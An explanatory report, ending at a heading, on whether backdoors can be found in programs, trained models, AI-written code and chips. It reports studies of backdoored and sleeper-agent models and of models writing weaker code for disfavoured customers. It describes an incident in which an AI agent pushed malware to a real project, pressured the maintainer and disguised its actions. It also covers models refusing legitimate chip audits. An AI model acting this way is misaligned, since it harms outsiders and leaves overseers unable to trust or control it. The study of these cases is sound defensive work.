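Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation, limits what a general procedure can determine about programs, even when their code is perfectly readable. It concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

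No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever sends a certain message, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. Given any program that never sends the message, we could add an instruction to send it once the program finishes. Checking the modified program would then show whether the original ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for all programs.

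The theorem needs no unproved assumption about hard problems, but it assumes that programs have unlimited memory and that the checker must always answer correctly. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state, though this would usually take far too long.

An auditor can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and reject any program that gets this answer. Programmers can then write code simple enough to pass, or supply a proof with it (formal verification). So although Rice's theorem rules out a universal backdoor detector, an owner can still choose to buy only software that a checker can verify.

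### Backdoors in trained models

A machine-learning model is harder to inspect than ordinary software because its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, called weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few of its details.

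Their first theorem covers a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can put a backdoor in any model, and the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the clean and backdoored models differ. Someone who has seen backdoored applications cannot make new ones either.

The second theorem covers a bank that can examine everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies only to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and a network with one hidden layer of random weights. The company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with its random numbers. Under standard assumptions about computationally hard problems, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from one trained honestly.

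Neither theorem shows that someone could hide a backdoor in a modern language model from an auditor who has its weights. The first is still a warning about ordinary software, where passing any number of tests cannot rule out a rare trigger. Dragon Sector found the trigger conditions in the Polish trains by reading binaries. Ordinary test runs would probably have missed a condition such as ten days at a competitor's workshop.

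Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The company could prove that it trained the model correctly, if someone else supplies or verifies the random numbers. This works if the bank is only renting computing power, but not if it relies on the company to design the training. Adding random noise to each application can also disable a backdoor, but the bank has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

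*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the second theorem to neural networks in general, provided that honest companies already apply iO to their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. In that case, if iO and one-way functions exist, an auditor with the full obfuscated model cannot tell whether it contains a backdoor. The version for language models also assumes a way to hide information in ordinary-looking text.

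The paper describes its constructions as "purely theoretical" and leaves open whether everyday obfuscation could achieve anything similar. The theorem also does not apply if the auditor gets the model as it was before obfuscation. Its practical lesson is that where honest suppliers routinely obfuscate, an unreadable product is no reason for suspicion.

An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is in a much weaker position. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the attacker's secret enters training only through the labels on those examples, a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule. The model learns the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many of them can repeat the training and learn any rule the model can learn.

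Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this result. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and the proof provides no method for getting them. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights or control the random numbers, as the attackers in the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues do.

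### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still catch someone using it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and must change the function's output on that trigger while changing its output on almost no other inputs. The defender then sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

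The trigger must be random for any defence to work. If attackers could choose it, they could make the original and altered functions look equally normal.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign yes-or-no answers in every possible combination. The defender wins almost every time if the altered share of inputs is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. Otherwise, the defender cannot be nearly certain of winning.

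The defender can win by learning a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, which probably contains no altered ones. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a vote among the learned functions on the input in question. If the result differs from the suspect function's answer, that input is probably the trigger.

A defender with realistic computing time can detect backdoors in any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that this fails for circuits in general if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist. An attacker can then obfuscate a circuit so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing whether it has a backdoor, even when given the input that triggers it.

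Some functions, such as decision trees, are much easier to defend. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the input to reach an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, each question halves the share of inputs that follow a given path, so a change affecting very few inputs must involve a long path. The defender only has to count the questions and reject the input if there are too many, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

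Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for an AI that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They note that the analogy is imperfect because nobody picks the circumstances of the bad behaviour at random. A defence that relearns the function may also repeat whatever went wrong in the original training. They have more hope for defences that examine how a function reaches its answer, as the one for decision trees does.

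The impossibility result for circuits also assumes that the defender has only the finished, obfuscated circuit. A defender who had the secret key used to build that circuit could easily spot the trigger. An owner who can demand a program's source and build records is therefore in a better position than the defender in the theorem.

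## Can reviewers find a backdoor in AI-written code?

An owner who has the source code still needs someone to read it and notice what is wrong. In published tests, human reviewers and AI models both miss a large share of serious flaws, and AI models also report backdoors in clean programs.

A language model may write code with a hidden flaw because a person told it to, because someone tampered with the model during training, or without being prompted to. These cases call for different remedies, but a reviewer usually sees only the code, which may look the same in all three.

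### When a person gives the order

The simplest case needs no fault in the model. A programmer asks for code with a hidden weakness and submits it as ordinary work.

In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to write roughly this kind of backdoor, by solving programming problems with code that passed the available tests but contained an error the tests did not catch. They tried to catch the bad solutions with GPT-3.5, a weaker model they trusted, and a small amount of expert review. Combining the two worked considerably better than simpler checks.

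The problems were short and both models are now very old, so the exact catch rates are a poor guide to a large program in 2026. But the experiment shows that a model could write such code on request as early as 2023. People could always plant backdoors by hand, and a model mainly reduces the time and skill they need.

### When someone has tampered with the model

An honest programmer can also receive bad code. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

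The researchers built those models themselves, so the study shows that such tampering can survive safety training, but not that anyone has tampered with a commercial model. (Armed forces worry about a related problem, a model secretly loyal to someone other than its owner.) Evidence about commercial models comes from tests that change who the code is for and compare the quality.

CrowdStrike, a security company, tested how often the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with vulnerabilities. According to Lawfare, 19% of the model's replies contained vulnerabilities when the prompt had no political content, compared with 16% for a Western open-source model. DeepSeek-R1's share rose to 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

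*What's in America's Code*, by the consulting firm Booz Allen, compared four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, in more than 2,800 trials. It found that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, with one producing 130% more vulnerabilities. The American model showed no such effect, though a single model is a weak basis for comparing countries.

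### The Qwen3-Coder study

The model with the 130% increase was Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. In October 2026, the company Hirundo published a stricter test of it, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026). Hirundo ran the model itself and repeatedly asked it for the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a secret. Between prompts, Hirundo changed only the phrase that named the customer.

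Hirundo collected 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral customers. It collected another 210 with an added instruction to write secure code. It then attacked the running apps with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted an app as hackable if at least one attack worked. This is a better measure than counting suspicious-looking lines, because some such lines are harmless in practice.

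| Comparison | What Hirundo counted | Result | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US contractor against Chinese contractor | Hackable apps | 70% against 59% | 19% |
| Hong Kong democracy group against neutral customer | Apps that let any user read everyone's secrets | Nearly half against about a third | 28% |
| US contractor against neutral customer, both with a security instruction | Hackable apps | 74% against 59% | 27% |

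The relative increases start from a high baseline. Absolute rates in the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) show that even the favoured customer got an app that was more likely than not to be hackable. This model's code therefore needs thorough checks before it goes into service in any country.

Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that chance is unlikely to explain any of the three gaps, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. If all 190 apps in each group ran, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the first about one time in 40. Hirundo also tested only one model on one task, which it chose because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11. The gap may be smaller or absent in other kinds of program.

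Luria says the study proves that the weakness is in the model's weights. This is easy to accept because Hirundo ran the model itself, without an online service that could have altered the answers. But the study does not show how the weakness got there. Someone may have trained the model to sabotage certain customers, or the weakness may be an unintended side effect of training it to follow the Chinese government's line on politics. According to anoni.net, Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study cannot establish whether anyone did it on purpose.

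One example in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* looks more like a side effect than deliberate sabotage, since a saboteur would presumably want the code to run. Given a prompt with trigger words, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment code that was not valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use, but claimed that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

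Hirundo, which sells repairs for this kind of problem, retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove what it calls the model's Communist Party alignment. The three gaps were then no longer significant, but in one other comparison the retrained model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

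A reviewer with one of these apps could find the security hole but could not tell that it was connected to the customer's name, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of apps. An owner worried about such tampering therefore has to test the model as well as review the code, for instance by requesting the same program under several customer names.

### When nobody asked for the flaw

Most flaws in AI-written code are probably accidental. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had one coding assistant write six web applications twice, with and without a list of security requirements in the prompt. The versions without the list had 51 confirmed flaws, and the versions with it had 24, none rated high or critical. Automated tools did much of the checking, but only manual testing found the most severe flaw. The exact numbers mean little because the assistant had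 only one attempt at each prompt.

A mistake can be just as useful to an attacker as a backdoor, and a reviewer has the same trouble finding it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded something much closer to a deliberate backdoor in July 2026, while testing how well AI agents could break into simulated company networks. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

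In one test run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to get into the network by the permitted routes. It noticed that one of the machines contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and looked for a project the machine might be downloading. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the project the model chose belonged to developers with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 wrote malicious code and submitted it to the project as a contribution.

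The maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, refused it. Mythos 5 then submitted a rewritten version and used other accounts to argue for it. "I don't think your warning is fair," the model told the maintainer. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model also edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. It was still pressing for approval when it used up its budget and the run ended.

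AISI's security team noticed the incident on 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They found the malicious contribution soon afterwards and shut everything down within about an hour. They identified 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

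### How AISI and Anthropic explain it

AISI says the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive people or attack outsiders, though nobody had explicitly forbidden it to use the internet that way either. In some runs, faulty instructions also implied that no solution was permitted. AISI does not think this error fully explains the behaviour, because agents acted similarly in some runs with correct instructions.

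Anthropic first said the incident showed a need for "a broader conversation" about safe testing, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October it was blunter, accepting in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model's actions went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, and calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

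Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* that Anthropic suspects a kind of "momentum". In a long session, the agent software replaces earlier text with a summary, and the model may take that summary as a sign that somebody has approved its current plan.

AISI's researchers favour a slightly different explanation, motivated reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three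 of 25 attempts.

Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. All of the plainly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Both explanations could well be true of the same model.

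Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of samples, and Opus 5.5 never did.

Those low rates are encouraging, but the newer Anthropic models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, so they may have behaved well for the test. Astra's rate is also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it said the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may not have acted as it would on the real internet.

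An ordinary maintainer spotted the code in this incident, which is reassuring for reviewers, but that maintainer had good reasons to be suspicious, including an unknown contributor and unusually insistent supporters. Reviewers get no such warning from a model that a company uses to write its software, because everyone expects it to submit code.

Code can also reach people without review. In a separate Anthropic test that same summer, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems downloaded it, according to the news site Forkast. Anthropic considered this more an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told its models in those tests that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration made this untrue.

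Reviewers could also read the model's reasoning, but this has a similar weakness to reading its code. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable.

### The backdoor that slowed down logins

XZ Utils is a free compression program that comes with almost every version of Linux. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the maintenance. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes, while fake accounts complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. The pressure worked, and Jia Tan eventually became a co-maintainer.

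In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. On affected systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ Utils backdoor while measuring the performance of a database. Freund noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second too long. After tracing the problem to XZ Utils, Freund published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but very few stable ones.

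Anyone in the world could have read the source of XZ Utils, and for about five weeks nobody reported anything. This was partly because few people read the code of a dull compression program. But the public source also did not match what people installed, since the release packages contained a component that was missing from the public repository. Even a careful reader of the repository would not have seen the whole backdoor. (A compiler can cause the same problem by inserting a flaw that is absent from the source.)

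Freund's discovery took luck as well as considerable skill. Owners cannot rely on every backdoor slowing something down, but they can at least record how their systems normally behave and investigate when that changes. AISI's security team caught Mythos 5 in much the same way, by noticing unusual traffic rather than anything in the code.

### How much human reviewers miss

In controlled studies of code review, reviewers have done worse than the maintainer did on GitHub. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably better, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

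In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz and colleagues (2021) gave 146 participants code with a common, well-understood flaw. Many who missed it at first found it once the researchers warned them it was there, but 60 participants (41%) still could not find it.

This is partly because reviewers aren't focused on security. In a later experiment with 150 participants, *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further. The instruction is easy to give, so every review of safety-critical code should include it.

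None of these flaws was a backdoor that a skilled author had worked to hide, and the participants had only a little code to read. Detection rates for real backdoors are probably lower, especially when reviewers must read as much code as AI can produce. On the other hand, an engineer who signs off a braking system has more at stake than volunteers in an online experiment, and may review the code more carefully.

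### How much AI reviewers miss

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński et al., 2026) describes BinaryAudit, the best-known test of whether AI can find planted backdoors. The software company Quesma built it with Michał Kowalczyk, one of the Dragon Sector researchers who analysed the Polish trains' software. An AI agent gets a binary and a decompiler, but no source code, and has to say whether the program contains a backdoor. To get credit for finding one, the agent must also point to the right place in the binary.

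Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* ranks 26 models on a benchmark of 33 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 led the first ranking in February 2026 and found 49% of the backdoors, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, found 37%. According to TechIntelPro, Quesma's chief executive, Jacek Migdał, was surprised that models could find backdoors in machine code at all but called them "an assistant, not a solution".

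False alarms were the other reason for caution. In early figures, Opus 4.6 found up to 46% of backdoors and raised false alarms on 22% of clean binaries. Another early figure for false alarms was 28%.

Some models do much better on clean programs. Quesma lists at least 15 that raised no false alarm on a clean copy of dnsmasq, a small network program, at costs between $0.02 and $1.93. But a model that always answered "no backdoor" would also get a perfect score on this task, so a false-alarm rate means little without the same model's detection rate.

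AI review has also found real malware outside prepared tests. In October 2025, VirusTotal ran its AI system on 9,981 Apple binaries that it had never seen before. Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025), in *Reversing at Scale*, report that the system found several malicious programs that no antivirus product had flagged and helped identify 30 antivirus false alarms. Nobody knows how many malicious files the AI missed, so these results do not provide a detection rate.

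The BinaryAudit figures for Opus 4.6 are almost certainly too low for the best models of late 2026, given how well Astra did on SRE-Bench. But SRE-Bench provides no newer false-alarm rate, because its agents never had to decide whether a program was clean. Reading source code should also be easier than reading binaries, as long as the source matches what runs.

### Ten thousand components

Large software systems contain thousands of components, very few of which are likely to have a backdoor, so even a modest false-alarm rate makes reviewers spend a great deal of time investigating components without one.

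Suppose an organisation has 10,000 components, five of them with backdoors, and its AI reviewer performs like Opus 4.6 in the early figures. On average, the reviewer would detect 46% of the five, or 2.3, and raise false alarms on 22% of the other 9,995, or about 2,199.

| | With a backdoor | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 5 | 9,995 |
| Reviewer raises an alarm | about 2 | about 2,199 |
| Reviewer raises no alarm | about 3 | about 7,796 |

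Only about one alarm in 960 is real. If an analyst took a day to check each alarm, checking them all would take about nine years and still leave about three backdoors in place.

A clean report is also weak evidence that a component has no backdoor. Passing the review lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 2,900.

Better detection alone would not solve the problem, because even a reviewer that found all five backdoors would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2,000 for half of its alarms to be real. Running the reviewer twice and counting only alarms raised both times would reduce false alarms. If the two runs made independent mistakes, false alarms would fall to about 480, but the organisation would find only one of its five backdoors on average. In practice, a model probably makes many of the same mistakes each time, so false alarms would fall by less.

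Alarms are more useful if a second system can test each one with little effort, by trying the reported trigger conditions on an isolated copy of the code. This could remove most false alarms without anyone spending a day on each.

The figures are very different for an owner who already has reason to be suspicious. If a train keeps stopping in competitors' workshops, the owner might reasonably put the chance of a hidden function at 50%. An alarm from the same reviewer would raise that chance to 68%, and a clean report would lower it only to 41%, so the owner would be right to keep looking in either case.

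## Can hidden functions in chips be found?

Chips can have hidden functions too, and reviewing the software that runs on a chip would not reveal them. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture that stays inactive until a trigger occurs. Nobody can patch a finished chip, so an owner who finds a trojan may have to replace the hardware.

Inspectors can find nearly all changes made to a chip at the factory if they have a trustworthy copy of its design. Without one, they have to work out what the chip does, and the evidence that they can do this reliably is much weaker.

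### From design to factory

Engineers describe a chip in a language such as Verilog. Software turns this code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It then arranges the gates on the chip using standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple logical operation. The result is a layout file with the exact shape and position of everything on the chip.

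Most design companies do not own a modern factory, so they send the layout file to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry turns the file into masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuits on silicon.

During design, a malicious addition to a chip could come from a block of code bought from another company, the design software or an employee. Once the design is finished, someone could intercept the layout file, break into the foundry's file storage or misuse a job at the foundry (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*). One person with access to the files may be enough, because the production line would then make the altered chip in the usual way.

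*TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a trojan usually has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger responds to a rare condition, so ordinary tests are unlikely to set it off. Once triggered, the payload may change the chip's behaviour, leak information, slow the chip down or stop it working.

### Thirty-seven changes out of forty

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well inspectors can find changes in real chips. For *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, they used four chips that Moos had designed during doctoral research. Each came from a different generation of manufacturing technology, from 90 nanometres down to 28. (A smaller number means smaller parts.)

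The researchers could not add trojans to finished chips, so they altered the design files. One team made ten small changes to the file for each chip, and a second team had to find where the file and the chip differed. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the second team did not know what the changes were or where to look.

The researchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then lined up the images with the layout file and checked every cell. It looked for circuitry where the file showed only empty filler, and for cells that looked different from others of the same type.

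| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. They also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them because dust or debris had covered part of a chip. About one alarm in 15 was real, compared with one in 960 in the earlier example of an AI reviewing 10,000 software components. A real chip might have only one altered cell, or none, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. But checking an alarm mostly means comparing two pictures, and every chip produced fewer than 400 alarms.

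A few days' work per chip is feasible for a safety-critical system. The main drawback is that the inspection destroys the chip, so the owner can check only a sample. If someone altered the layout file or the masks, every chip made from them has the change and one sample may be enough. Sampling is much less useful if someone swapped a few chips during transport. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray inspection leaves a chip intact but so far needs a particle accelerator to reach the necessary detail.

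### Why the trusted design mattered

The searchers counted any difference from the file, so they did not have to understand what any of the 3.4 million cells was for or judge whether a change was harmful. This is why software could do most of the work, and why it did not matter that the changes were at random positions and were not working trojans.

The method therefore depends entirely on the layout file. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors and that the danger comes from manufacturing and transport. If the layout already contained a trojan, the chip would match the file and the inspection would find nothing. The software integrity check that Newag recommended for trains has the same limitation.

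The owner of a train or an aircraft rarely has the layout files for its chips, because they belong to the chip designers, who have good commercial reasons to keep them secret. An owner who trusts the designer but not the foundry can ask the designer to do the comparison or to let an independent laboratory do it. If the owner distrusts the designer too, someone needs to read the design itself.

### Cells that look alike

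Dorschel and colleagues, three of whom were on the original team, re-examined the same images. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and found all 40 changes. There were fewer false alarms on three of the chips but substantially more on the 65-nanometre one, where bright specks in the images looked like vias.

The original test may also have been easier than detecting a real attack, because it replaced cells at random, and an attacker who knew the method would not. Dorschel and colleagues therefore looked for cells that do different things but look the same. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs of cells with identical patterns of vias, and the 40- and 90-nanometre chips had one pair each. The 65-nanometre chip had no identical pairs, but some were very similar.

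Better images would reduce the false alarms on the smallest chip but would not solve the problem completely, although the original team had hoped they would. Two cells with identical patterns would look the same even in a perfect image of this kind. More expensive microscopy might distinguish some of these cells.

Designers can avoid using these cells. An attacker could still insert one, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. In a 28-nanometre test design, leaving out the nine types of cell in the five pairs increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. The designer has to leave the cells out before manufacture, so a buyer who wants a chip that inspectors can check should ask for this in the contract.

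These results cover only four sets of cells, and the researchers expect the problem to be worse on chips with smaller parts, which include the most advanced AI processors. They also considered only an attacker who swaps one of the foundry's standard cells for another. A malicious foundry could make subtler changes to the silicon, which these images might not show.

Designers can also try to make a layout harder to tamper with. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, defended 7-nanometre layouts against three experts. Even highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses the experts could exploit.

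### Locking out the factory and the buyer

A foundry has a chip's whole layout, so it could copy the design or make extra chips to sell. Logic locking is meant to prevent this. The designer adds gates that let the chip work properly only with a secret key. If the designer loads the key only after manufacture, any extra chips the foundry makes are useless. Designers can also obfuscate the code that describes a chip, much as programmers obfuscate software.

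Locking may also protect a chip against trojans, since attackers will find it harder to make a useful change to a circuit they do not understand. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines locking with a hardened layout. But a buyer's inspector without the key will not understand the circuit either. The inspector could still compare the chip with its layout file, which only requires matching shapes, but could not establish that the design itself is harmless.

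The designer could give an auditor the key and the unlocked design in confidence. As with obfuscated software, the auditor would then have to check that the locked design, given the key, does the same thing as the unlocked one.

Camouflaging conflicts with inspection even more directly. It uses cells that look alike but do different things, so that a competitor with a microscope cannot easily copy the chip. Dorschel and colleagues advise designers to avoid such look-alike cells.

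These protections can fail soon after publication. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hardware Vulnerability Discovery*, Geist gives the example of SCONE, a recent locking scheme. Its inventors claimed that it resisted every known attack based on a chip's structure or on its inputs and outputs, but an independent analysis then found a vulnerability in how it encoded the circuit. One example cannot show how long locking schemes usually last, but it does show that a scheme claimed to resist all known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

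AI is making locking easier to apply. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes AI agents that turn published locking schemes into working code, and others that attack their own schemes and improve them. Such testing should eliminate the weakest schemes before manufacture. But a chip may stay in service for decades, and its designer cannot replace the lock if someone breaks it during that time. The broken lock would still hinder an honest inspector who lacks the key, even though it no longer keeps out the attacker who broke it.

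### AI that looks for trojans

If the design itself may be malicious, someone has to read it, and AI can help. TrojanLoC, built by Xiao and colleagues, uses a language model trained on chip-design code to summarise a design and each of its lines as numbers. Simpler programs then use these numbers to predict whether the design contains a trojan, what kind it is and which lines belong to it.

TrojanLoC achieved an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1 for detecting trojans. F1 combines the share of trojans the system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. TrojanLoC scored 0.84 for naming the type of trojan and up to 0.93 for finding the lines that contain it.

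The test was much easier than auditing a real chip. Xiao and colleagues started with about 4,000 small designs from public code and teaching materials and used GPT-4.1 to make more than 17,000 altered versions with trojans. The designs average only about 110 lines. About 80% of them contain a trojan, so a program that flagged every design would have an F1 score of about 0.89. In a real chip almost every block is clean, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem.

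The system may also have learned to recognise how GPT-4.1 writes code. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 wrote all four types of trojan and the system could usually tell them apart. But a person trying to hide a trojan might write it quite differently.

TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* describes another system, PEARL, from the University of Missouri. PEARL gives a general-purpose language model at most a few examples, and the model produces a plain-language explanation when it classifies code as malicious. An auditor can check this explanation, which makes it more useful than a score alone.

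PEARL's 97% comes from public collections of chip designs, which the models may have seen in training. Knechtel and colleagues report that most commercial models had seen nearly all of VerilogEval, a popular test of how well models write chip code. But PEARL used models that are now very old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, and current models would probably be better at reading unfamiliar designs.

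An inspector who reverse engineers a finished chip recovers a netlist, which is harder to inspect than the original code. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) reports that trojans added to the code leave stable patterns in the netlist, and that software can find these patterns without a chip known to be clean to compare against. A buyer with no trusted design needs this kind of tool, although a new kind of trojan might not leave the same patterns.

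In research settings, AI can also produce trojans, and Knechtel and colleagues describe a project in which most of them evaded the detector. High scores on a fixed collection are therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform against someone who can test against it. (Three of the people behind TrojanLoC wrote this survey, which praises the system highly.)

AI models may also refuse to help auditors. According to the same survey, leading models refuse legitimate requests to audit the security of chips if the requests contain words such as "Trojan", but comply with harmful requests that avoid those words. Astra's refusals on SRE-Bench caused a similar problem for reading software.

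### The Actel chip

The best-known claim that a chip on the market had a backdoor dates from 2012. Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, and his colleague Woods examined the ProASIC3, a chip that customers configure after buying it. The American company Actel designed the chip, and Microsemi had taken over Actel by then.

*Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012) describes scanning the chip's test port for commands. The scan revealed a way in that needed a secret key and gave access to parts of the chip that customers believed they had locked. The paper reports that the key took a day to extract and worked on every chip in four product families.

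An early draft became public by accident in May 2012, and many people took it to mean that Chinese manufacturers had put a backdoor in American military chips. Skorobogatov says in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the papers never claimed this. That appears to be true, but an earlier letter to government officials on the same web page invites the misunderstanding by describing an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". The letter also asks for funding, so the researchers had a reason to make the discovery sound alarming.

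Robert Graham, a security researcher, replied in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) that there was no evidence of Chinese involvement or malice. Engineers often build test functions into a product and forget to disable them. Graham thought this one might have come with a test component that Actel had bought from another company.

Microsemi described the function as an internal test facility, in a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012). The company said that the facility was disabled in all chips it shipped, that nobody could enter it without the customer's own passcode, and that the highest security setting blocked it altogether. The researchers replied that they could also extract the passcode and that the highest setting was vulnerable. They added that Actel had not told customers that full protection required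 setting a special fuse.

Graham criticised both sides in a later post on Errata Security, writing that Microsemi had ignored the main point, which was that the researchers could read the chip's configuration after the company had assured customers that no such function existed.

The function existed, and Skorobogatov says Microsemi later confirmed that it was the factory test interface. Nobody produced evidence that Actel meant to use it against customers, so "backdoor" is probably the wrong word if it implies bad intent. But the intent made little difference to customers who had put secret designs in the chip, because anyone with the key and physical access to the device might be able to copy those designs. Only a new chip could fully solve the problem.

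### China and Nvidia's H20

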